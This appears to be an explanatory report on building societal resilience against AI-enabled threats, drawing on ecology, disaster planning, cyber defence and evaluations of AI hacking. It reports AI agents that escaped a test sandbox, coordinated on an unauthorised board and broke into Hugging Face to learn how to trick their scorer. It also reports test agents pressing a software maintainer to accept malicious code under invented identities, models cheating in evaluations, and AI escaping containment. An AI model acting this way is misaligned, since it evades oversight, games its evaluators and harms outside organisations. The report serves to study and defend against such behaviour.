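# Societal resilience against AI-enabled threats: what cyber defence and counter-terrorism offer

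## What does resilience mean, and why apply it to AI?

Societal resilience is the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. A shock is a sudden event, such as an attack or a failure, that disrupts a system people depend on. Governments have long planned for floods, epidemics and blackouts in roughly these terms. In the past few years, researchers have begun to do the same for AI-enabled threats, meaning harms that AI makes easier, cheaper, faster or larger, whether an attacker intends them or an AI system fails in ordinary use. Planning is harder when there is an attacker because, unlike a storm, an attacker can watch the defences and change plan. The people with the most practice against such opponents work in cyber defence and counter-terrorism.

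### From forests to power grids

According to the timeline in GSDRC's *Disaster resilience on the international agenda*, nineteenth-century students of materials were the first to use the term "resilience", followed by psychologists in the 1940s and ecologists in the 1970s. C. S. Holling, who introduced it to ecology, distinguished resilience from stability, two properties that his colleagues had conflated (Holling, 1973). Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates on the way. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and still persist.

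A system can be resilient without being stable, or the reverse. In Holling's account, the spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on the fir forests of eastern Canada, has broken out six times since the early 1700s, destroying much of the mature fir each time. The forest is very unstable, but it persists because young fir grows back and the outbreaks spare the spruce and birch that fir would otherwise crowd out. Lake Michigan's trout seemed stable but had little resilience. The catch stayed around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then collapsed, and the fish were close to extinction by the 1950s. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was built. Holling thought the lamprey was almost incidental, because decades of fishing had reduced the stock's capacity to absorb shocks, with no obvious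 sign of trouble, and some other shock would have come along.

Later, Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, gave the two ideas new names. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance and speed of return to normal. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can take before it turns into a different kind of system. People who care about engineering resilience look for fail-safe designs, which do not break, while those who care about ecological resilience look for "safe-fail" designs, in which parts break but the whole survives. Pursuing one kind can reduce the other. In the 1950s and 1960s, insecticide protected Canada's pulp mills from the budworm, which encouraged more mills and left the forest open to a worse outbreak than anyone had seen. A power company makes much the same trade-off when it sells its spare transformers because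 nothing has failed lately.

Disaster planners borrowed the term "resilience" from ecology and psychology, as Alexander (2013) describes in *Resilience and disaster risk reduction*. Graveline and Germain (2022), in *Disaster Risk Resilience*, cite a count of more than 200 papers on resilience in risk and disaster management in 2017, up from 30 in 2008. Security officials adopted the term too, and in 2013 the Obama administration titled its directive on protecting essential systems "Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience". Alexander warns that reducing disaster risk often means changing a place rather than preserving it as it was, and that people who expect the ecological model to settle which to do are likely to be disappointed.

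### The four functions

The United Nations' disaster-reduction office defines resilience as the ability "to resist, absorb, accommodate to and recover from the effects of a hazard", as quoted in the Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *Resilience and Disaster Risk Management*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts guided, uses nearly the same verbs to classify protective measures.

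A house on a country road in a winter storm illustrates four parts of resilience. Resistance makes the shock less likely or less severe, as when the electricity company cuts back the branches above the line beforehand. Absorption keeps essentials going during the shock, which for the family means using a wood stove and a torch. Recovery restores normal life, as a crew mends the line and the family restocks the freezer. Adaptation reduces the damage from the next storm, for instance by burying the cable.

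The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples for AI-enabled cyberattacks that follow the same sequence. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, makes break-ins rarer. Dividing a network into segments lets an operator cut off infected machines while backup systems carry the critical work. Offline copies of its data let an organisation rebuild without paying a ransom. Afterwards, it reports the incident to a qualified body so that others can learn from it. These familiar practices come from precedents that had nothing to do with AI, and the report finds little concrete evidence about how well most of them work when AI is involved.

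Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, telecommunications and payments, whose loss would endanger life, the economy or the state. Much of it depends on operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers, so an intruder in the network can cause physical damage. These systems also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights kept running late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work.

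Vulnerability means the conditions that make a society or system more likely to suffer harm from a given threat. At a waterworks, these might include a pump controller that anyone on the internet can reach, or having only one engineer who remembers how to run the plant by hand. Security engineers also use the word more narrowly, for a single flaw in a program. The definition refers to a given threat because resilience is always resilience to something, as Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*. A town with excellent flood defences may have no plan for a forged emergency message in its mayor's voice.

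### Where society can step in

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a five-step chain leading from AI development to harm and its wider impact. Someone develops an AI capability, which then diffuses, meaning it becomes available to various users. Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. An initial harm follows, and then a wider impact.

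Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two steps by changing which AI capabilities exist or who can obtain them. Adaptation takes the available capabilities as given and reduces the resulting harm at three points. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the consequences of a successful one. Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

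Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes to one particular person with a message designed to trick that person into giving up access. With their general examples of model restrictions filling in the first two steps, the case runs like this:

| Step | What happens | What could prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a general-purpose model that can write convincing personal messages | Train the model to refuse such requests |
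| Diffusion | The model reaches a growing number of users | Release it in stages; cut off customers who break the terms of use |
| Use | A criminal has it write to the staff of an arms manufacturer | Avoidance: make staff names and contact details hard to find; make punishment credible |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into sensitive files | Defence: train staff; flag suspicious mail; let very few people open the files, and only with colleagues' approval |
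| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die | Remedy: keep false documents among the real ones; weaken the incentives for engineers with unwritten know-how to go and work for that state |

People who think only about keeping intruders out tend to miss the last row, where the theft has succeeded but the company can still spoil what the thief took. Bernardi and colleagues put punishment under avoidance, even though a court acts after the crime, because a credible threat of punishment discourages the criminal beforehand. Military strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as distinct from deterrence by denial, in which the defender makes the act too difficult to be worth trying.

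A companion essay for general readers, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, applies the same analysis to ordinary financial fraud. The defence includes better spam filters and public awareness, and the remedy is insurance or compensation for the victims. Insurance is a partial remedy because the victim gets some money back but the thief keeps what was stolen.

The chain helps people think of measures but does not rank them. Bernardi and colleagues also apply it to election manipulation, cyberterrorism against infrastructure and the gradual handover of decisions to AI, and for all three they decline to judge how likely the threat is or whether the measures they list are any good. They leave that judgement to a three-step cycle that they think society has to keep repeating. People first identify, forecast and assess the risks, then identify and compare possible responses, and finally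 put the chosen ones into practice and measure the effect. At the arms manufacturer, the security team would learn from a developer's tests that a new model writes persuasive mail, compare the cost of staff training with that of a better filter, adopt one, and count how many employees still click.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for the capacity to keep this cycle going. That is narrower than the meaning in the International AI Safety Report, where adapting is one function among four. But their definition emphasises a point the list of four functions can obscure: someone has to notice a new danger before anyone can prepare for it.

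### Restricting the models, or preparing for them

Bernardi and colleagues do not reject the simplest policy, which is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading at all, but they expect it to become less effective, largely because training costs are falling. By one estimate, the computing to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A rule that covers every model above a fixed level of capability therefore applies to more and smaller developers each year, and may eventually apply to private individuals.

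Safeguards are also unreliable. Some developers release models without them. Small teams can cheaply remove them from models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) can be downloaded, and users can get around the safeguards of other models through prompting. Restricted models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company offered it to researchers on request. Even restrictions that hold block good uses along with bad ones. Removing virology from a model's knowledge, for example, prevents it from helping medical students with the subject as well as bioterrorists.

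Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, approaches the same question from a security perspective in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She shares most of the concerns of people who favour tight restrictions, accepting that AI may well make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that society cannot currently stop them reliably. But she disagrees that the only answer is to keep models with these capabilities out of general circulation indefinitely.

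Toner distinguishes between rules aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any given moment, and rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Regulators watching the frontier have a small number of very expensive projects to track. The task of controlling a fixed capability grows every year, because the cost of reproducing it drops steeply once somebody has reached it. Toner compares this to what would happen if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

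Toner calls the delay between a capability's first appearance in a leading laboratory and its availability to everyone an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can teach infrastructure operators what to expect, build the best available models into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment, and plan for the aftermath of a large attack. Toner offers these measures as a sketch and says she is not an expert in cyber or biological security. A modest delay in open release lengthens the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it, because people can start preparing as soon as they see the capability coming.

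This argument is weakest on the length of the buffer. Toner wrote that it often takes only a couple of years for a task to move from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip in a laptop. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton researchers who also favour resilience, give a shorter estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They put what the public can get at most a few months behind the frontier. The two estimates measure somewhat different things, since running on a laptop is a harder test than being available online. Even so, a few months is very little time to retrain the staff of every water company in a country. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that preparing is urgent. One could also conclude that a short buffer makes each extra month of delay more valuable, and that restriction deserves more effort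 for as long as it works.

In practice, the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, which is a restriction, because it gives society time to adapt, and Toner supports limited delays. They disagree about whether restriction can remain the main defence permanently. The falling cost of training is strong evidence that it cannot, at least for any capability that people can copy.

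### What adaptation may not manage

Resilience may be too slow. Its supporters often cite motor cars as a success story. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving brought road deaths down from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept rising. But by then cars had been filling the roads for decades. Effective measures against smoking also took decades to arrive after the harm was common knowledge. Bernardi and colleagues concede the difficulty, and add that some damage may be permanent if nobody contains it in time.

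AI may itself shorten the time available to prepare defences. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that as AI takes over more of the work of AI research, offensive capabilities could arrive before the defences against them, and that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. But it also allows that faster progress could prompt governments to reform, and that AI forecasts could give earlier warning. *Small models, big threats* (2026) cautions that even where defenders have the advantage in theory, firms may lack the money and skilled people to use it, and that for some threats the attacker has the advantage to begin with.

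Kapoor and Narayanan answer from the history of computer security. When worms first spread across the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, paying outsiders to report flaws, and getting better at patching, and nobody responded by restricting access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders came to rely on them. The transition was not painless, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, and schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Their answer works well for software, because the owner of a system can fix it. It applies less easily to biology, because nobody can patch the human body. There, they argue instead that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that society can intervene at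 each of these points.

A harder objection is that some harms leave nobody able to recover. In Holling's grassland example, once shrubs and trees have taken over an overgrazed range, removing the cattle does not bring the grass back. Toner accordingly limits her argument to people misusing AI, with which humanity has some comparable experience. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control. The framework of Bernardi and colleagues has trouble with the same case, because its remedy for harmful AI decision-makers is for government agencies to remove them from power, which assumes that the agencies still can.

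A 2026 commentary in Lawfare observes that some of the most serious dangers might come from AI that companies use internally. Rules about release would not cover these dangers, and neither would a plan to prepare during the buffer between a model's invention and its spread, because the developer is the first user.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) offers the most interesting reply. Stopping a runaway AI system might require the authorities to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure, which could itself do great harm. A society that cannot manage for a while without its networks may hesitate to give that order until it is too late. Ordinary preparation for blackouts would therefore help with containment by making its effects bearable. This argument is plausible, but it applies only if someone notices the problem and the shutdown succeeds, so prevention remains the only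 protection in other cases.

### Who is supposed to adapt?

The remaining objection is political. Simons and colleagues, who work on resilience themselves, argue that the word "resilience" can reinforce the idea that the technology is coming regardless, and can pass responsibility for coping with it to people "downstream", whom others then cajole into adjusting. They note that technology companies already use the word in promotional material and in arguments against regulation.

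Supporters' own arguments for resilience give the suspicion some basis. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". They argue on principle that toolmakers should not bear the burden of what criminals do with their tools. But somebody has to pay for resilience measures such as spam filters and backup generators, and as the International AI Safety Report notes, developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create.

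The idea of adaptation does not require this arrangement. Bernardi's chain shows where a measure would act but not who must carry it out, so a legislature could require the developer to fund the remedy. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) attaches two conditions to its call for a more resilient society: handing a task to an AI system should not erase the responsibility of the people and institutions behind it, and those who build resilience should consider where both the harms and the benefits fall. Simons and colleagues try to measure what companies themselves contribute. For example, they ask whether a firm that sells AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) gives customers the means to detect a failure and recover from it, and whether its policies limit use in critical settings. They tested the method on Microsoft's public documents, so for now it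 captures only what a company publishes about itself, and an outsider would still have to check whether the safeguards work.

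## How does AI change the contest between attackers and defenders?

There is more evidence about cyberattacks than about any other AI-enabled threat, because testers can measure them in simulated networks and investigators can study real break-ins. By late 2026, AI systems could carry out long attacks on weakly defended networks without human help, and criminals and states were using them against real organisations. Most of the techniques are old, but AI lets attackers apply them faster and more cheaply, and to some extent lets more people use them.

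### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of advanced AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

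A real intrusion combines dozens of such skills, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full network takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, but it got stuck among the ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

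That result was out of date within about a month. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each at least eight hours long, on every attempt, so these tests can no longer measure its limit. The doubling time is uncertain because it depends on few long tasks and partly on experts'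 guesses about how long people would need.

The most important limitation of AISI's ranges is that they have no security staff or detection software, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate set of tests from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, gives some reason to think defences still matter. The agents it tested could alter their attacks to get past protective software, but they left warning signs when they did. They also missed less obvious ways in and struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in.

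AISI's results could also overstate or understate what AI can now do. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may have come from shortcuts. But the models were still improving when they reached AISI's spending limit, and developers have since released stronger ones.

### Attacks on real organisations

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the campaign, which targeted around 30 organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*. Criminal attacks followed. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, lists seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, including the extortion of a database's owner. Some of the seven were deliberate attacks,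 while others involved AI systems that escaped containment.

Reports of such attacks multiplied in the autumn of 2026. Many involved agentic offensive frameworks, software packages that let a language model run the stages of an intrusion. By November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations (*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, 2026). A spokesperson declined to tell the journalist Jonathan Greig how many federal agencies were affected (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026).

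CISA judges that the frameworks let attackers work faster and against more organisations at once, but change neither the techniques attackers use nor the flaws they target. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, an industrial security consultant's survey of the autumn's evidence, reports much the same view from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC found that the tools gave a typical attacker no new ability and exploited weaknesses left by years of neglected maintenance, such as missing authentication and passwords left in shared code. Google's analysts described the attacks as unsophisticated and noisy, but successful.

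Anthropic's records support the same conclusion. All 13,873 observations of malicious activity in one of its reports fitted MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. But Anthropic also found that the most dangerous attackers differed from the rest by letting an agent choose and combine the techniques with no human involved, which the catalogue had no entry for. It is therefore somewhat misleading to call these attacks "nothing new", even though each step was already known.

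It is harder to say how much extra damage AI has caused. Ampyx Cyber cites a Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and incident-response firms, most of which reported 30% to 100% more breaches in October 2026 than in an earlier period. The timing fits the agencies' accounts, but some of these firms sell help to victims, and a count of breaches does not show how many would have happened without AI.

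### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, although no person had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The agents got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them cheat on the test (OpenAI, 2026). Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common stated reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

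The incident offers some evidence of how AI agents fare against active defenders, which AISI's undefended ranges could not test. Hugging Face had a working security team, yet the agents still obtained credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's AI-based monitoring flagged them, and its staff contained the intrusion and found no tampering with public models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Staff first tried commercial models, but these blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to an openly available model on its own machines.

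AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar episode later that month, in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. The worst case was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The episode shows that an organisation can be attacked even when no person intends to harm it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

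### Lower cost, greater speed, more attackers

*SoK*, a review of AI and critical infrastructure security (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), lists three consequences of AI-driven attack capabilities: attacks cost less, more people can carry them out, and defenders have less time to respond. These consequences threaten different defenders, though people often treat them as one.

Lower costs matter most to organisations that were previously not worth attacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimates that one full-length attempt at The Last Ones, a cyber range, costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The latter two are Chinese models that anyone can download. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, a human expert would cost $2,000 for 20 hours on the same range. This comparison favours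 the models, since none of the three finished the range and the expert presumably would. But at a few dollars an attempt, an attacker can afford many failures, so a village school or small water company can no longer rely on being an unprofitable target.

Faster attacks hurt organisations that rely on people noticing in time. Ampyx Cyber, citing Microsoft, reports that a China-aligned group used an agentic framework to try to sign in to the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations, at 2,900 attempts a minute. In several cases, the group had privileged access to cloud systems within three hours of first contact. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning would have been too late. But speed also makes attackers easier to detect. Google saw one agent test 27 cloud permissions in 23 seconds, which no person would do by hand, and CISA advises defenders to watch for such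 bursts.

There is less evidence that AI has already created many new attackers. NCSC analysts expect AI tools to let more states and other groups break into networks, and these groups might come to include terrorists. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. This gap is the preparation time that Toner called an adaptation buffer, and it is much closer to Kapoor and Narayanan's "few months" than to her couple of years.

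If the lag between closed and open models held, openly available equivalents of Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026, though AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match that model's jump in capability. The NCSC found that current frameworks add little to a typical attacker's abilities, which suggests that this autumn's attacks came mostly from existing attackers doing more.

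### How long a flaw stays open

The effect of speed is easiest to see in the exposure window, the time between the moment attackers can exploit a flaw and the moment an owner fixes it on a given system. Counting both from the day the flaw becomes public, the calculation is a subtraction:

exposure = days until the owner installs the fix − days until attackers can exploit the flaw

If the fix comes first, the exposure is zero. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

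| System | Days until the fix is in place | Exposure if exploitation takes 30 days | Exposure if exploitation takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office computer with a careful owner | 14 | 0 days | 13 days |
| Office computer with a slower owner | 45 | 15 days | 44 days |
| Pump controller with a yearly service, flaw announced mid-year | 180 | 150 days | 179 days |
| Pump controller with a yearly service, flaw announced just after the service | 365 | 335 days | 364 days |

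The slower owner's exposure nearly triples. The careful owner, who used to be safe from this flaw, is now exposed for almost two weeks. Patching faster makes sense for both.

Faster exploitation also adds 29 days to the pump controller's exposure, but the controller was already open to attack for about five months in one case and eleven in the other. If several flaws become public between services, it may almost never be safe. Its owner could reduce the exposure by servicing it more often, but that can mean shutting down the pump. Here, AI mainly changes the number of known flaws and the number of attackers trying them. The owner's better option is to make the controller hard to reach by isolating it from other networks. Ampyx Cyber argues for this, saying that industrial operators have never been able to patch as fast as attackers move, and cites a count of 134,000 industrial control systems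 reachable from the internet.

One day is a plausible assumption. Darktrace, a security company, saw automated attacks on the React2Shell flaw within days of its disclosure, and attackers compromised one vulnerable cloud system less than two minutes after it went online. Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before it is disclosed. Such flaws are called zero-days, and OpenAI's agents found and used several in July. If attackers find a flaw 20 days before disclosure and the owner patches it 45 days after, the system is exposed for 65 days, and the owner does not know about the flaw for the first 20.

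### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers to search for flaws. The best public test of this was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched about 54 million lines of code. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the code and produced repairs for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The contest showed that machines can both find and repair flaws, though the competitors worked on code that the organisers had prepared.

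Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that hunts for unknown software flaws, has found them outside competitions. In 2024 it found one in SQLite, a very widely used database program, before the faulty code reached an official release. In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw that attackers already knew about and were preparing to use, and that it was fixed before they could do so.

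A more ambitious idea is to rewrite old code so that whole classes of flaw cannot occur, which, if done well, also removes flaws that nobody has found yet. DARPA's TRACTOR programme aims to translate programs automatically from C, an old language in which memory errors are easy to make, into Rust, which prevents most of them. Google DeepMind's CodeMender repairs flaws and also rewrites existing code to make it safer. In its first six months it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. It is hard to prove that a rewritten program does everything the old one did, including the quirks that other systems depend on, and an error in the rewrite could itself shut down a power station.

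Developers can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to vetted organisations, through Project Glasswing, because wide release could greatly increase attackers' abilities, according to Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool*. OpenAI runs a similar scheme and admitted Hugging Face to it after the break-in. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that Mythos has already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Glasswing deliberately uses the adaptation buffer, but it favours organisations large enough to get onto the list, and members may not be able to use the model well. CISA reportedly received access before it had clear guidance from the White House.

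Besides searching code, defenders can use AI to detect and investigate intrusions and to automate the response, as AISI and the NCSC recommend in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. Hugging Face has shown that detection and investigation can work in a real attack. Automatic response is less proven, and the NCSC's plan for "blue" agents that contain breaches in real time, as Futurescot describes it, is still a vision.

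### Finding a flaw does not fix it

After somebody finds a flaw, somebody else has to confirm it, write a repair, test it and release it, and then every owner has to install it. AI has greatly sped up finding flaws and is beginning to speed up repairing them. But installation depends on thousands of separate organisations, many of which cannot restart their systems at will.

The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that have gone unnoticed for years. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a hospital's staff can test and install 20 updates a month, and its suppliers used to release 20. If the suppliers now release 60, after six months the hospital will be 240 updates behind and less safe, even though its staff are working as hard as before.

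The hospital may even be less safe than if nobody had looked for flaws. An unknown flaw is dangerous only if an attacker discovers it independently. Publishing a fix reveals that the flaw exists, and a skilled attacker can often work out from the fix what was wrong. Phones and browsers that update themselves receive the fix within days, but the hospital takes longer and remains exposed until it installs it. Defensive programmes that count only the flaws they find therefore miss whether the fixes reach vulnerable systems in time.

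### Does AI favour attack or defence?

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage a technology gives attackers or defenders. The best argument that AI will favour defence is that software makers can search for flaws just as attackers do, but earlier and with full access to their own code, and can continue until few are left. Kapoor and Narayanan think earlier flaw-finding tools favoured defenders in this way. The argument depends on makers finding and repairing serious flaws faster than new code adds them, and on system owners installing the repairs. It is stronger if defenders get the best models first, and AISI's figures suggest that this lead lasts months.

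Defenders also have the advantage of knowing what normal activity on their own network looks like, which is how Hugging Face caught its intruders. This advantage holds while AI agents' activity stands out, but the NCSC expects agents to become stealthier.

Attackers are traditionally thought to have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to close them all. Automated search adds to this advantage because an agent can try every possible way in with little effort from the attacker. But an intruder in a well-segmented network still has to take many more steps, each of which might raise an alarm, and the agents in *AgentCyberRange* struggled with these steps.

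A newer argument, made by the NCSC in *One does not simply defend agentically*, is that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can. One likely reason is that mistakes hurt defenders more. A criminal loses very little if an agent crashes a server, but a hospital whose agent wrongly disconnects a ward causes the kind of disruption an attacker would want. Defenders must therefore supervise their agents and move more slowly. They also obey usage rules that attackers evade, as Hugging Face discovered. Vetted access can solve the problem with usage rules, but defenders will still need to supervise their agents until they are reliable enough to act alone.

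AI's benefits to attackers and defenders may also cancel out. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, the advantage would then probably move to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, insiders and attacks on physical equipment. A power company would still be exposed to insiders and physical attacks.

Asking who gains from AI seems more useful than looking for a single balance between attackers and defenders. A browser maker that can repair a flaw and update every user within days probably gains, while the owner of a 20-year-old control system probably loses. In November 2026 the NCSC warned, in *Cyber chief*, that AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure would come within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

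The rise in breaches this autumn suggests that attackers are ahead for now. Breaches would rise in much the same way even if defenders had the long-run advantage, because attackers can exploit a known flaw immediately, while fixes take months to spread. If defenders do have that advantage, breaches should fall first among organisations whose software updates automatically.

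## What can be borrowed from cyber defence?

A hospital that is hundreds of updates behind has to plan for the day an intruder gets in. For a long time, security teams put most of their effort into the perimeter, where firewalls and passwords keep strangers out of an organisation's network. In *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues proposed defending systems "from the inside out instead of from the outside in". The guidance assumes that a capable attacker will breach the defences and stay, and may go unnoticed for months or years.

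Cheap attacks make this assumption more sensible. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attacker makes n attempts, then

chance of at least one break-in = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a perimeter stops all but one in a thousand attempts to break in. An attacker who can make 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting in, while one who can make 5,000 has a chance of more than 99% against the same perimeter. This calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, so it exaggerates the danger from an agent that keeps repeating an approach that has already failed. It still shows why a defender facing AI agents should spend some of the budget on dealing with break-ins after they happen.

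### Six functions and four goals

NIST (2024) divides the work of managing security into six functions in version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework. Earlier versions were for critical infrastructure, while this one is for organisations of any kind or size. A hospital preparing for ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, would use the functions like this:

- **Govern:** the board makes one executive responsible and decides what it will demand of suppliers.
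- **Identify:** staff list the hospital's equipment, data and suppliers, and discover that the scanners run on an old version of Windows.
- **Protect:** they restrict who can reach the scanners and train people to handle suspicious mail.
- **Detect:** monitoring software flags a nurse's account that is copying thousands of files at three in the morning.
- **Respond:** the security team locks the account, disconnects the ward's computers and reports the incident.
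- **Recover:** technicians rebuild the machines and restore the files.

NIST wants organisations to work on all six functions at once, with governance informing the rest. The framework describes outcomes and lets organisations choose how to achieve them. An organisation writes down which outcomes it achieves now and which it wants, then works to close the gap between them. A hospital could do this honestly and still set its targets too low, so using the framework is weak evidence that an organisation is secure.

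The cyber resiliency guidance has four goals for how a system behaves under attack: anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt. The last three match absorption, recovery and adaptation in the winter-storm example. The first, anticipate, means staying prepared and takes the place of resistance.

NIST points out that an organisation can withstand an attack it has not detected. A hospital that can treat patients from paper records can do so whether an attacker or a burst pipe has disabled its computers. Recovery is harder, because staff must decide how far to trust the data they restore, and an attacker may use the confusion to get back in.

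### How the techniques limit damage

NIST lists 14 techniques for reaching these goals and defines them broadly enough to apply to systems without computers, such as a water-powered sawmill. Twelve of them help against accidents as well as attacks. The other two, deception and unpredictability, work only against an opponent who can be misled.

Layered defence puts several barriers in an attacker's way. If three barriers each stop nine attempts in ten and fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. But they give little more protection than a single barrier if one stolen administrator's password can switch them all off.

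Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its work requires, so that an intruder can do less with a stolen account. It applies directly to AI agents. For example, an agent that sorts invoices needs to read a mailbox but not to send payments. The technique fails if an intruder can collect other people's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

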